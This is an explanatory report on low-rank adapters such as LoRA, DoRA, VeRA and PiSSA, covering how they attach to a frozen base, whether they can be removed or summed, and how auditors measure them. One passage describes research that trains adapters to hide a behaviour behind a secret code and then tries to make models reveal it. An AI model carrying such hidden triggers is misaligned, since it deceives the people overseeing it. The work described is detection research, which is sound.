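# Low-rank adapters kept separate from a frozen base model

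## How a low-rank adapter changes a model without rewriting it

A low-rank adapter is a small file of numbers that changes how a trained neural network (the base model) behaves without changing its weights. The most common kind is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). One base model can support many adapters. Each adapter has its own file, so its owner can copy it, sign it, load it into a running server or delete it. Removing the adapter restores the original model bit for bit.

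*Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes LoRA as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models, and *Adapters as Data* (Grävinghoff, Wehmeyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that public repositories hold hundreds of thousands of LoRA adapters.

### Weights, fine-tuning and rank

A language model represents text as lists of numbers, called vectors, and passes them through a stack of layers. Most of the arithmetic in a layer is multiplication by weight matrices. A weight matrix W is a rectangular grid of numbers that turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. Training sets the numbers in the weight matrices. GPT-3, the largest model Hu and colleagues worked with, has 175 billion of these numbers.

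Fine-tuning is further training on narrower material, such as medical questions or a company's support logs. Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so a weight matrix W becomes W + ΔW. The difference ΔW, or delta, has exactly as many entries as W. Anyone can subtract the old weights from the new ones and save the delta in a separate file, but that file is as big as the model. A hundred fine-tuned copies of GPT-3 take up about 35 terabytes.

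LoRA shrinks the delta by limiting its rank, which is the number of independent directions in a matrix. In a matrix of rank 1, every row is a multiple of a single row, so that row and a column of multipliers are enough to rebuild the matrix. A matrix of rank r is a sum of r such matrices. LoRA writes the delta as the product of a tall matrix B with r columns and a wide matrix A with r rows, so its rank cannot exceed r. Geometrically, this means the adapter responds to an input only through a few directions, and an input at right angles to all of them produces no response. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) explains this for image models.

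Hu and colleagues guessed that the delta would have a low rank, based on earlier evidence that fine-tuning needs few degrees of freedom, and tested the guess on GPT-3. On WikiSQL, a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries, adapters on two of the attention matrices in each layer scored 73.4% at rank 1 and 73.5% at rank 64. Full fine-tuning scored 73.8%, a difference within the noise. They did not expect a low rank to be enough for every task, and suggested that teaching a model a language absent from its training might well need the full matrix.

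In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines published *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments on Llama and Qwen models with ranks from 1 to 512. LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized instruction and reasoning datasets, but fell behind when a dataset exceeded the adapter's capacity. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its answers, rank 1 was enough to match full fine-tuning. The company's explanation is that rewards provide little information for the adapter to store. Ten thousand maths problems with 32 attempts each provide about 320,000 bits, at roughly one bit per attempt, while a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter Llama has 3 million parameters. LoRA matched full fine-tuning only when adapters were on all the layers. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, and in the newer experiments attention-only adapters did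 clearly worse, even with the same number of parameters.

### The forward pass

With an adapter in place, a layer computes

y = Wx + sB(Ax), where s = α/r.

A compresses x to r numbers, B expands those r numbers to the size of the output, s scales the result, and the layer adds it to Wx. Training changes A and B but not W. The trainer picks the constant α beforehand. Because BA is a sum of r rank-1 matrices, dividing α by r turns the sum into an average, so changing the rank hardly affects the best learning rate. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate changed by less than a factor of two between rank 4 and rank 512.

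At the start of training A holds random numbers and B holds zeros. B(Ax) is then zero for every input, and a model with an untrained adapter gives exactly the base model's outputs. Setting both matrices to zero would have the same effect on the first output, but training would never get going, because the gradient that moves each matrix is proportional to the other one. With A random and B zero, the first step moves only B, and changes to A begin to count as B grows. For anyone keeping records this is convenient: whatever difference there is between the adapted model and the base arose during training. (Some variants, such as OLoRA, do alter the base weights before training begins.)

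A 4096 by 4096 matrix in one layer has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A and B have 16 × 4096 = 65,536 numbers each, or 131,072 in total, which is 0.78% of the original. Rank 1 would need 8,192. For GPT-3, at rank 4 and with two matrices adapted per layer, Hu and colleagues reduced the checkpoint (the saved file of weights) from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A hundred such adapters plus one copy of the base take about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full checkpoints.

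A small adapter file can still have a strong effect. Hu and colleagues measured the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of a rank-4 update to an attention matrix in GPT-3. The update's norm was 6.91, compared with 61.95 for the matrix itself. But along the directions that the update used, the original matrix's norm was only 0.32, so the adapter was about twenty times as strong there as the base.

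### Attaching and detaching, in a 2 by 2 case

Let W have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). Let the adapter have rank 1, with A = (1, −1), B the column (1, 2), and α = 2, so that s = 2.

For the input x = (3, 1), the base gives Wx = (7, 6). A reduces the same input to one number, 3 − 1 = 2. B turns this into (2, 4), the scale doubles it to (4, 8), and the layer's output is (11, 14). No entry of W has changed, so removing the adapter's term (4, 8) restores the output to (7, 6). The input (1, 1) is at right angles to A, so A reduces it to zero and the adapter doesn't change the layer's output.

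The delta sBA has the rows (2, −2) and (4, −4). Adding it to W gives a single new matrix with the same outputs:

| State | Stored base matrix, by rows | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter detached | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (7, 6) | (3, 4) |
| Adapter attached | (2, 1), (1, 3) | (11, 14) | (3, 4) |
| Adapter merged | (4, −1), (5, −1) | (11, 14) | (3, 4) |

*Attaching* an adapter switches its term on at run time, and *detaching* it switches the term off. Neither changes the base weights. *Merging* an adapter replaces W with W + sBA. Nobody can tell from the merged matrix, with rows (4, −1) and (5, −1), which part came from the base, because any number of splits would produce it. Someone who still has the adapter can *unmerge* it by subtracting the delta, which is exact with whole numbers but less so with the rounded numbers that real models use. *Combining* adapters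 means using several at once, by summing them or routing between them.

Hugging Face's *LoRA* guide documents commands for managing adapters in PEFT, the company's fine-tuning library. `set_adapter` selects the active adapter. `merge_adapter` merges it into the base weights but keeps its factors so that `unmerge_adapter` can reverse the merge later, while `merge_and_unload` merges it and drops the factors from memory. `add_weighted_adapter` builds a new adapter from existing ones, for instance with weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The guide calls this "merging" too, but this report calls it "combining" because it leaves the base model unchanged.

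### Separable and additive updates

Adapters are older than LoRA. In *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019) inserted small new layers into BERT, a text model from Google. Each new layer compresses its input to a few numbers, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result to the original size and adds the input back in. Like LoRA's, these layers have almost no effect at the start of training. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, the method averaged 80.0 against 80.4 for full fine-tuning, while training 3.6% as many parameters per task. The method also retrains BERT's normalisation settings for each task, so recovering the base model requires restoring the original settings as well as removing the inserted layers.

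An update of this sort is *separable*: its owner stores it apart from the base and can remove it, leaving the base bit for bit unchanged. An update is *additive* when its delta can be computed from the adapter alone and added to the base weights. A 2019-style layer is not additive because it contains a nonlinear function, and no fixed matrix has the same effect on every input. Plain LoRA is both separable and additive. Merging a LoRA update adds its delta to the base weights, so the update is no longer separable. Several later variants of LoRA lack one of the two properties.

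Inserted layers can't be merged into the base weights, so they have to run one after another with the rest of the network, which slows the model down. Hu and colleagues measured the delay on GPT-2 medium. For a single short input, the time per pass rose from 19.8 milliseconds to between 23.9 and 25.8, depending on the design. With 32 inputs at once, the increase was only 2 to 3%. LoRA could avoid the delay by merging its adapter into the base weights, so part of the original case for LoRA was that the adapter didn't have to stay separate. The same paper also described keeping the base in memory and swapping only A and B.

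Keeping the adapter separate has become common, for reasons that Thinking Machines set out in 2025. A single server can hold many adapters in memory and answer requests for all of them in one batch. Training needs fewer accelerators, because gradients and the optimiser's running averages are stored only for the adapter. Full fine-tuning usually needs about ten times as many accelerators as running the model does, while LoRA needs only slightly more than running it. The adapter files are also small enough to load and move quickly. These reasons all concern cost and convenience, and adapters came to offer auditing and rollback more or less as a by-product.

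In *Mixtures of SubExperts for Large Language Continual Learning*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2025) list the drawbacks of keeping adapters separate when a model has to keep learning. Adapters accumulate and take up storage, and the server has to load the right one for each task. Training an old adapter on a new task can also overwrite what it learned, because freezing protects only the base model.

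### What an adapter file holds

Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* describes an adapter as two files. The first, `adapter_model.safetensors`, holds the factors A and B for every adapted matrix, under names that identify the layer and the matrix. The second, `adapter_config.json`, is a short text file that records the rank, α, the target modules (the kinds of matrix that the adapter applies to), and the name and revision of the base model. Neither file contains the base weights. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* gives the example of a 350-million-parameter model with an adapter weights file of 6.3 megabytes. Tools have no generally agreed format, but converting between formats is easy. Thinking Machines provides a function that converts adapters from Tinker, its training service, into the same two files without downloading the base model.

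The settings matter as much as the factors. In the 2 by 2 example, changing α from 2 to 4 doubles the adapter's effect and moves the output from (11, 14) to (15, 22), even though A and B stay the same. A record of only the weights file would miss this change. The settings also may not identify the base model exactly. Hugging Face recommends including its name but lists only the adapter type and the target modules as the minimum, and its own sample file leaves the base revision empty.

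### The comparison with a software diff

An adapter works much like a diff, the list of removed and added lines that programmers use to record a change to code. Applying a diff to the old version produces the new one, and reversing it restores the old. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2023) built on this similarity in *Git-Theta*, which extends Git, the usual version-control system for code, to track model weights. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model with LoRA, saving the new version took 0.27 gigabytes, compared with 11.4 for a system that stores the whole file again.

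An adapter can be stored and undone like a code patch, but reading it doesn't show what it changes in the model's behavior. A reviewer who reads in a code diff that a spending limit went from 10 to 100 knows what changed. Git-Theta compares two models by listing which groups of parameters someone added, modified or removed, and a reviewer who learns that the query matrix in layer 12 is different can tell almost nothing about what the model will now do. Printing the numbers wouldn't help. Two files can differ in every entry and have the same effect, since B = (2, 4) with A = (0.5, −0.5) gives the same delta as the factors in the example above. The numbers also have meaning only relative to one particular base. A code patch normally fails when the surrounding lines don't match, but an adapter with matrices of the right shape can load onto the wrong base without an error.

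In *W2T*, Han, Neri and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict an adapter's properties from its weights. They first converted each update to a standard form so that equivalent factors would look alike. The network's predictions of adapters' scores on a science quiz correlated at 0.99 with the real scores. For identifying which emotions appeared in an adapter's training text, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy, averaged here over the emotions) was 5.7 out of 100.

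Another option is to ask the adapted model itself what changed, though *Introspection Adapters* (2026) calls such self-reports unreliable without special training. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 rank-1 adapters, each of which gave a model a favourite topic that surfaced only after a secret code. They then trained one further adapter to make the altered models name their topic. On 100 unseen cases with Qwen3-4B, the answers averaged 4.76 out of 5. On models whose adapters were trained on news stories instead, the same further adapter scored 1.25, barely above the untrained model's 1.00. A version trained to report the secret codes got none of the 100 right on any of the five models they tried.

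## How DoRA, VeRA, AdaLoRA and other variants affect separability

Researchers have published many variants of LoRA since 2021, mostly to raise accuracy or shrink the file. Tools often offer these variants as settings of the same LoRA command, so two files that are both called "LoRA adapters" can behave quite differently when someone removes, measures or adds them together.

Four questions bring out the differences:

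- Does detaching the adapter leave the original base, bit for bit?
- Can someone compute the delta without having the base?
- Is the delta low-rank?
- Can someone sum two such adapters and get exactly the sum of their deltas?

Two plain LoRA updates to the same weight matrix can always be combined into one. Their sum, s₁B₁A₁ + s₂B₂A₂, is the product of two larger matrices, one with s₁B₁ and s₂B₂ side by side and the other with A₁ stacked on A₂. This product has rank at most r₁ + r₂. That does not guarantee that the model will behave well with both adapters on.

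### AdaLoRA: a different rank for each matrix

LoRA normally gives every adapted matrix the same rank. *AdaLoRA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this wastes capacity. With the number of trainable parameters fixed at 0.28 million on DeBERTaV3-base, a text model, adapters on the feed-forward matrices did better than those on the attention matrices, and adapters in the top layers did better than those in the bottom layers. AdaLoRA therefore moves rank from one matrix to another during training.

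AdaLoRA writes the delta as PΛQ, where P is tall, Q is wide and Λ is diagonal. This form is modelled on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of rank-1 pieces at right angles to one another, each scaled by a singular value. The diagonal entries of Λ serve as the singular values. They start at zero, so the untrained adapter has no effect. A penalty during training pushes the pieces towards being at right angles.

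At intervals, for example every 100 steps, AdaLoRA scores every piece in the model by how sensitive the training loss is to it, and sets the strengths of the lowest-scoring pieces to zero. It keeps their columns of P and rows of Q, so a piece dropped by mistake can come back. The total rank starts at about 1.5 times the target, shrinks on a schedule, and stays fixed for the last stretch of training. On GLUE, AdaLoRA averaged 89.31, against 88.34 for LoRA with slightly more parameters. Most of the rank ended up in the feed-forward matrices and the top layers. *Scaling Down to Scale Up*, a 2023 survey of fine-tuning methods, notes that the running scores take up more memory as the model and the rank grow.

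AdaLoRA adapters remain separable. Multiplying P by Λ gives B = PΛ, and with A = Q the result is a plain LoRA adapter, from which the owner can delete the zeroed pieces. Each matrix has its own rank, so no single number describes the adapter's rank. Adapters can also be summed, but pieces from different adapters generally aren't orthogonal, so the old strengths no longer measure the strengths of the combined update.

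### VeRA: small vectors around shared random matrices

Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2023), in *VeRA*, started from a storage problem. A rank-16 LoRA adapter on the query and value matrices of GPT-3 takes 288 megabytes, so a million users with one adapter each would need 275 terabytes. VeRA fills A and B with random numbers, never trains them, and uses the same pair in every layer. Each adapted matrix gets only two trained vectors, d and b:

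ΔW = Λ_b B Λ_d A

Here Λ_d and Λ_b are diagonal matrices with d and b on their diagonals. The vector d rescales the r numbers that come out of A, and b rescales the output of B. The delta starts at zero because b does. For a square matrix of width n, VeRA trains n + r numbers, compared with 2nr for LoRA. For GPT-3 at rank 16, this shrinks the adapter file from 288 megabytes to 10.5.

On six GLUE tasks, VeRA matched LoRA's average score of 87.8 on RoBERTa-large while training 61,000 parameters instead of 800,000. On the smaller RoBERTa-base, VeRA averaged 85.2 and LoRA averaged 86.6.

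VeRA's formula doesn't include the base weights, so VeRA is additive and can be detached exactly. But a file that holds only d and b can't be used without the random matrices. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest storing the seed, the starting number from which a random number generator can rebuild them. This works only if the generator, the matrix shapes and the order of the draws are also the same, so storing the matrices themselves is safer for a long-term archive.

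VeRA's delta need not be low-rank. Its random matrices take up no storage, so r can be large, and the RoBERTa-base experiments used r = 1024 on 768 by 768 matrices. Such a delta can have full rank even though it comes from only 1,792 trained numbers.

Two VeRA adapters can be combined by adding their deltas, but not by adding their vectors. Suppose both adapters share the random matrices A and B, and every entry of their vectors d and b is 1. Each delta is then BA, and their sum is 2BA. Adding the vectors instead makes every entry 2, so the delta becomes 2 × 2 × BA = 4BA. Using both adapters together therefore requires keeping both pairs of vectors.

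*PVeRA* (2025), a successor to VeRA, learns a probability distribution over the adapter's r intermediate numbers. The server can use the distribution's mean, which gives one fixed delta, or draw fresh values at run time to estimate the model's confidence. If it draws fresh values, it has no single delta to record, and the same adapter file can give different outputs for the same input.

### DoRA: separable, but not additive

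In *DoRA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared how LoRA and full fine-tuning change a weight matrix. They split each column of the matrix into a length and a direction and measured how much each changed. Under LoRA the two changes rose together, with a correlation of 0.83. Under full fine-tuning the correlation was −0.62, so a large change in one tended to come with a small change in the other. They suspected that LoRA has trouble learning both at once, so they made the lengths separate trainable parameters, called magnitudes, and used the low-rank factors to update the direction. DoRA's correlation was −0.31. On eight commonsense tests it raised LLaMA-7B's average from 74.7 with LoRA to 78.4, and it reached 77.5 with half the rank.

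The derivation is simplest with rows. DoRA adds the usual low-rank term to W, and then stretches or shrinks each row until its length equals the trained magnitude for that row. For row i the rescaling factor is

dᵢ = mᵢ / (length of row i of W + sBA).

Let D be the diagonal matrix of these factors and I the identity matrix. The adapted matrix is D(W + sBA), so the delta is

ΔW = D(W + sBA) − W = (D − I)W + sDBA.

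The term sDBA has rank at most r, as in LoRA. The term (D − I)W is the base matrix with every row rescaled. The delta therefore depends on the base both through this term and through the factors in D, which depend on row lengths computed partly from W.

Let W have rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), both of length 5. Let BA have rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), let s = 1, and let the trained magnitudes be 5 and 6.

1. W + BA has rows (4, 4) and (0, 5), with lengths of about 5.66 and 5.
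2. The rescaling factors are 5/5.66 ≈ 0.88 and 6/5 = 1.2.
3. The adapted matrix has rows of about (3.54, 3.54) and (0, 6).
4. Subtracting W gives a delta with rows of about (0.54, −0.46) and (0, 1).

BA has rank 1, but the delta has rank 2 because neither of its rows is a multiple of the other. Only the magnitude changes the second row, since BA adds nothing to it.

The same is true of full-size matrices. If W is an n by n matrix of full rank and none of the factors is 1, then (D − I)W also has rank n, and adding a rank-r term can lower that by at most r. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix and r = 16, the delta has rank at least 4080. Storing the delta exactly in LoRA form would take about twice as much space as the matrix itself.

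If the same small DoRA adapter is attached to a different base, with rows (0, 5) and (5, 0), the delta has rows of about (0.98, −0.10) and (1, 0). A plain LoRA adapter would have added the same BA to both bases. So someone who has a DoRA file but not its base can't compute the delta.

Detaching a DoRA adapter still restores the base model exactly, because DoRA never modifies W. However, the software has to switch off the rescaling as well as the low-rank term. Setting s to zero disables a LoRA adapter, but with DoRA the magnitudes still apply, so the second row stays at (0, 6) instead of returning to (0, 5).

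Summing DoRA adapters works badly. Someone who has the base can compute two DoRA deltas as full matrices and add them, but the result no longer has the magnitudes that either adapter learned. If two people had trained identical adapters with the delta from the example, adding both deltas to W would give row lengths of about 5.1 and 7, instead of the 5 and 6 stored in both files.

#### Rows or columns

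DoRA implementations differ on whether they rescale columns or rows. Liu and colleagues define one magnitude per column, and *BoRA* (2024), a later variant, describes DoRA the same way. *Source code for torchtune.modules.peft._utils*, from a PyTorch fine-tuning library, rescales rows. *CrossVLA* (2026), which fine-tunes a robot-control model, also has one magnitude per output, or row. With column rescaling, D multiplies the matrices on the right, and the delta becomes W(D − I) + sBAD.

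If software reads the magnitudes 5 and 6 from the example as column lengths, the delta has rows of about (2, −0.25) and (0, −0.31), which produces a different model. This mistake should show up at loading if the matrix isn't square, because the list of magnitudes will have the wrong length, but a square matrix will load without that warning. The PyTorch code also raises no error if the magnitudes are missing from the file, and merges the remaining factors as plain LoRA.

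#### The cost of leaving DoRA unmerged

Liu and colleagues' claim that DoRA adds no delay compared with LoRA applies only after merging. An unmerged DoRA layer needs the row lengths of W + sBA, so the software multiplies out BA in full. On Llama-3.1-8B, Hugging Face's *Weight-Decomposed Low-Rank Adaptation (DoRA)* reports that DoRA takes 139% more time and 4% more memory than LoRA. Caching cuts the extra time to 17% but raises the extra memory to 41%, because the cache holds both BA and the lengths. *CrossVLA* rebuilds the whole adapted matrix on every pass, and its peak memory during evaluation was 26.17 gigabytes, compared with 17.93 gigabytes for LoRA at the same rank.

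Some of this computation is unnecessary once training is over, because D is then constant for a given base and holds only one number per row. A server could store D and compute D(Wx + sB(Ax)) with little more computation than LoRA needs. Hugging Face instead recommends merging the adapter into the base, which removes the slowdown but gives up separability.

### PiSSA and LoftQ: adapters that start from a changed base

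A LoRA adapter starts at zero, but PiSSA and LoftQ start from an adapter that already holds part of the model.

Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024) argue in *PiSSA* that LoRA wastes early training steps because its initial gradients are small or point in random directions. PiSSA computes the singular value decomposition of W, initialises the adapter factors B₀ and A₀ from the r components with the largest singular values, and freezes the remainder, W_res = W − B₀A₀. Training then updates those largest components directly. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Mistral-7B scored 72.86% with PiSSA and 67.70% with LoRA, while LLaMA 2-7B scored 53.07% with PiSSA and 42.30% with LoRA.

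Before training, the residual and the adapter add up to W, so the model's outputs match the base's apart from rounding. But the frozen matrix is now the residual rather than W. For example, if W has rows (4, 0) and (0, 1) and r = 1, the strongest piece has rows (4, 0) and (0, 0). PiSSA splits this piece into the column B₀ = (2, 0) and the row A₀ = (2, 0), leaving a residual with rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). If training moves both factors to (2, 1), their product has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). Adding the residual gives a trained matrix with rows (4, 2) and (2, 2).

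Detaching the adapter now leaves the residual, a model missing the strongest part of every adapted matrix. Attaching the adapter to the original W counts the strongest part twice, giving rows (8, 2) and (2, 2).

Meng and colleagues give a conversion that avoids both problems. If training ends with the factors B′ and A′, then

W_res + B′A′ = W + (B′A′ − B₀A₀).

The part in brackets is an ordinary additive delta on the original base. It can be stored as one LoRA adapter by placing B′ and B₀ side by side and stacking A′ on top of −A₀. This makes the shared inner dimension 2r, so the rank is at most 2r. In the example, the delta has rows (0, 2) and (2, 1), so its rank is 2 even though the original adapter's rank is 1. After conversion, the four answers are the same for PiSSA as for LoRA.

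The conversion needs B₀ and A₀, so the trainer has to save them or recompute them exactly. Hugging Face's LoRA guide offers a fast, approximate decomposition whose result depends on the number of iterations, so saving them is safer. Adding B₀A₀ back to the residual restores W only up to rounding, so recovering the base model bit for bit requires the original file.

MiLoRA and OLoRA change the base in a similar way. *KaSA* (2024) describes MiLoRA as moving the r weakest pieces into the adapter instead of the strongest. OLoRA uses a different matrix decomposition and subtracts the resulting product from the base. The same algebra converts adapters from both methods.

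Quantizing a model to 4 bits rounds each weight to the nearest value on a coarse grid. LoftQ starts the adapter as a low-rank approximation of the rounding error, so that the quantized base plus the adapter is closer to the original model than the quantized base alone. For example, if a weight is 2.4 and the grid is whole numbers, the stored weight is 2 and the adapter starts at 0.4. If training moves the adapter to 0.7, the learned change is 0.3, but the adapter file holds 0.7. Detaching the adapter leaves 2, so the rounding error returns. Attaching it to the unquantized weight gives 3.1 instead of 2.7.

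The full version of LoftQ alternates between adjusting the adapter and requantizing the base, so it produces its own quantized base, which must be stored. Hugging Face offers a one-step version that changes only the adapter and works with the ordinary quantized weights, though it may be less accurate. Detaching that adapter leaves exactly the ordinary quantized base.

With LoftQ, as with PiSSA, subtracting the starting adapter from the trained one isolates the change learned in training, which has rank at most 2r. Adding this change to the unquantized base doesn't reproduce the trained model exactly, because the starting adapter corrected only part of the rounding error.

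### IA3 and orthogonal fine-tuning: multiplying instead of adding

IA3, a method from 2022, trains vectors that rescale the keys and values in attention and the inner activations of the feed-forward layers. Rescaling a layer's outputs has the same effect as rescaling the rows of its weight matrix, so the adapted matrix is LW, where L is a diagonal matrix of learned factors, and the delta is (L − I)W. This is the DoRA formula without the low-rank term. As with DoRA, the delta depends on the base weights and usually has high rank, even though the adapter file is tiny. Methods that train only the scale factors of a quantized model also change the weights by multiplication.

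Orthogonal fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues mention as a method for image models, replaces W with WR, where R is an orthogonal matrix. R rotates all the rows of W together, preserving their lengths and the angles between them. It starts as the identity, and the delta is W(R − I).

Both kinds of adapter can be removed exactly as long as the software keeps L or R separate from W and skips the multiplication. If one IA3 adapter multiplies a signal by 1.5 and another by 2, applying both multiplies it by 3, whereas summing their deltas multiplies it by 2.5. Two IA3 adapters give the same result in either order, but rotations in three or more dimensions generally don't. The sum of two rotation deltas usually isn't a rotation delta, so it loses the property that the method was designed to preserve.

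### Delta-LoRA and ReLoRA: writing to the base during training

Delta-LoRA trains B and A in the usual way, but after each step it also adds a multiple λ of the change in their product to the base:

W_new = W_old + λ(B_new A_new − B_old A_old).

If λ stays constant, the intermediate products cancel, and the base moves by λ times the difference between the final product and the product at the step where the writing began. In exact arithmetic, the total delta has rank at most 2r, and someone who knows λ and both products can undo the change. But each addition rounds the stored weights, so only a saved copy of the original base guarantees a bit-for-bit return.

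ReLoRA is a 2023 pretraining method that repeatedly trains a low-rank adapter, merges it into the weights, and starts a new one. Each cycle adds an update of rank at most r, so the total change after N cycles can have rank Nr. Its purpose is to build a high-rank change from low-rank updates, which take fewer resources to train. The final adapter holds only the last cycle's update. A trainer who saved every cycle's factors could reconstruct the total change up to rounding, but the method doesn't require keeping them after the merge. Losing the starting weights matters little in pretraining, because people seldom want to return to a partly trained model. ReLoRA is a poor fit for a deployed model that has to stay reversible, unless someone keeps the original.

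### What serving engines accept without merging

In 2026, the documentation of the main serving engines covers plain LoRA and few of its variants. vLLM, a widely used open-source server, reads an adapter's settings before loading it. Its mid-2026 code stops with an error if the settings specify DoRA, and it also rejects adapters with trained biases or fully retrained layers. It accepts rank-stabilized LoRA, which differs from plain LoRA only in replacing the scale α/r with α/√r.

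The check requires a rank, a list of target modules and a value for α. VeRA has no α, so a VeRA file in its own format would fail the check. AdaLoRA isn't on the check's list of rejected features, and folding Λ into one of the factors turns an AdaLoRA file into a normal LoRA file.

PiSSA is riskier because vLLM's check ignores settings it doesn't recognise, including the adapter's initialisation method. An unconverted PiSSA adapter has the same shape as a LoRA adapter, so it can pass the check. On the original base, it would then double-count the strongest pieces, as in the example above.

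SGLang, another open-source server, limits adapters by rank and target module. Its documentation doesn't mention any variants, so it is unclear from the documentation whether SGLang supports DoRA. NVIDIA's Dynamo, which manages fleets of such servers, lists LoRA loading as supported with vLLM, experimental with SGLang and unsupported with TensorRT-LLM. Hugging Face's PEFT can run an unmerged DoRA adapter, but according to its LoRA guide, it can't do so in batches where requests use different adapters.

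Training tools support more variants than serving tools do. NVIDIA's *Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning (PEFT)* offers DoRA alongside LoRA, with the same adapter structure. Someone who trains a DoRA adapter there and wants to serve it with vLLM has to merge it into the base model first or use a low-rank approximation.

The same guide has two layouts even for plain LoRA. One uses a single adapter for the query, key and value matrices together, and the other uses a separate adapter for each. Splitting the single adapter into three is exact because each new adapter gets a copy of A and its own share of the rows of B. Combining three adapters of rank r into one can require a rank of 3r, which may exceed a server's limit.

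### The designs compared

The table leaves rounding aside, except where it decides whether the base comes back bit for bit.

| Design | Does detaching restore the base exactly? | Delta computable without the base? | Low-rank delta? | Can two be summed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Yes | Yes | Yes, at most r | Yes |
| AdaLoRA | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a different rank for each matrix | Yes |
| VeRA | Yes | Yes, with the random matrices or their seed | Not necessarily | Yes, but not by adding the vectors |
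| DoRA | Yes | No | Usually not | Only as full matrices, and the learned magnitudes are lost |
| PiSSA, as trained | No, it leaves the residual | Only with the starting factors | Yes, at most 2r | Only after conversion |
| PiSSA, converted | Yes | Yes | Yes, at most 2r | Yes |
| LoftQ | Only the quantized base, which the full version has changed | Only with the starting factors | Yes, at most 2r for the learned part | Only the learned parts |
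| IA3 | Yes | No | Usually not | Only as full matrices; applying both multiplies the factors |
| Orthogonal fine-tuning | Yes | No | Usually not | Only as full matrices, and the sum is usually not a rotation |
| Delta-LoRA | No, not without a saved copy | Only with λ and the factors from when writing began | Yes, at most 2r if λ is constant | Only after reconstructing both deltas |
| ReLoRA (2023) | No, not without a saved copy | Only with every cycle's factors | Up to Nr after N cycles | Only after reconstructing both deltas |

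## What an adapter's size, rank and declared base reveal

Because a plain LoRA update is additive, an auditor can measure it without loading the base model. The auditor can use the two adapter files to work out how large the update is, how many directions it actually uses, how it is spread over the layers, and which base model it is declared to fit. These measurements take little compute and are good at exposing broken adapters, but they are much worse at distinguishing harmless adapters from harmful ones.

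### Norm and singular values from the factors

The usual measure of size is the Frobenius norm of the delta. Multiplying out BA would give it, but for a 4096 by 4096 matrix at rank 16 this takes 268 million multiplications, and the result is 128 times as large as the factors. There is a shortcut through two r by r matrices. BᵀB holds the dot products of B's columns with one another, and AAᵀ holds the dot products of A's rows. Then

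‖sBA‖² = s² × trace(BᵀB · AAᵀ).

Both matrices are symmetric, so the trace is simply the sum of their entrywise products.

For example, a rank-2 adapter with s = 1 might have a B with columns (3, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1) and an A with rows (2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). BᵀB is then diagonal with entries 25 and 1, and AAᵀ is diagonal with entries 4 and 9. The delta's squared norm is 25 × 4 + 1 × 9 = 109, so its norm is √109, about 10.44. The full delta has rows (6, 0, 0), (8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), and its squared entries also add up to 109.

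The singular values show how the delta divides its strength among directions. Han and colleagues compute them exactly in three steps:

1. Factor B into Q_B R_B and Aᵀ into Q_A R_A. This is the QR factorisation. Each Q has perpendicular columns of length 1, and each R is r by r.
2. Multiply the small matrices to get the core M = R_B R_Aᵀ.
3. Compute the singular values of M, and multiply them by s.

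The Q matrices only rotate, so M does all the stretching and has the same singular values as BA. In the example, R_B has 5 and 1 on its diagonal and R_A has 2 and 3, so the singular values are 10 and 3. At width 4096 and rank 16, the computation takes on the order of 2 million operations instead of 268 million.

The auditor gets one norm for a whole adapter by squaring the norm of each adapted matrix, adding the squares and taking the square root of the sum.

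This works for plain LoRA and for designs that have been converted to it. With DoRA, the norm of sBA leaves out the trained magnitudes. An unconverted PiSSA adapter will have a very large norm even if it has learned nothing, because it holds the largest singular components of the base weights.

### Why B and A mean little on their own

Let G be any invertible r by r matrix. Replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A changes both factors, but

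(BG)(G⁻¹A) = BA,

so the adapter does exactly what it did before. In the example, let G have rows (1, 1) and (0, 1). B's columns become (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 1), and A's rows become (2, 0, −3) and (0, 0, 3). The norm of B rises from 5.1 to 7.1 and the norm of A from 3.6 to 4.7. The delta is the same, and so are its norm and its singular values.

An auditor who looks at the factors separately can therefore overestimate or underestimate the adapter's effect. If G multiplies everything by 1,000, B looks alarmingly large and A looks negligible. Someone who checked only A would also think an untrained adapter changes the model's behavior, because only B starts at zero.

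This is why Han and colleagues convert each update to a standard form before giving it to their network. In one test, they made adapters for an image model from subsets of a celebrity photo collection and trained several networks to predict each subset's facial attributes. The best network given the raw factors had an F1 score of 15.6 out of 100. Their own network, given the singular values and directions, scored 50.4, and an older network that also accounts for the choice of G scored 48.6.

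### Declared rank, effective rank and layers

The rank in the settings file is only an upper limit. A rank-64 adapter may put nearly all its strength into three or four directions. Effective rank measures how widely that strength is spread. One common definition divides each singular value by their total, computes the entropy of the resulting shares, and raises e to that power. Two equal singular values give 2, 10 and 3 give 1.72, and 10 and 0.1 give 1.06. Other definitions give other numbers, so a record of effective rank has to include the formula.

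*Structure Over Scale* (2026) measured effective rank in adapters trained by reinforcement learning. At rank 8, the average effective rank was about 59% of the rank declared in the settings file. The average effective rank was 13.8 at rank 64, 9.7 at rank 128, and 18.0 at rank 256, which is 7% of the declared rank.

Effective rank doesn't show whether training worked. The runs at ranks 128 and 256 both collapsed, but the rank-256 adapter had a higher effective rank than the working rank-64 adapter, and the rank-128 adapter had a lower one.

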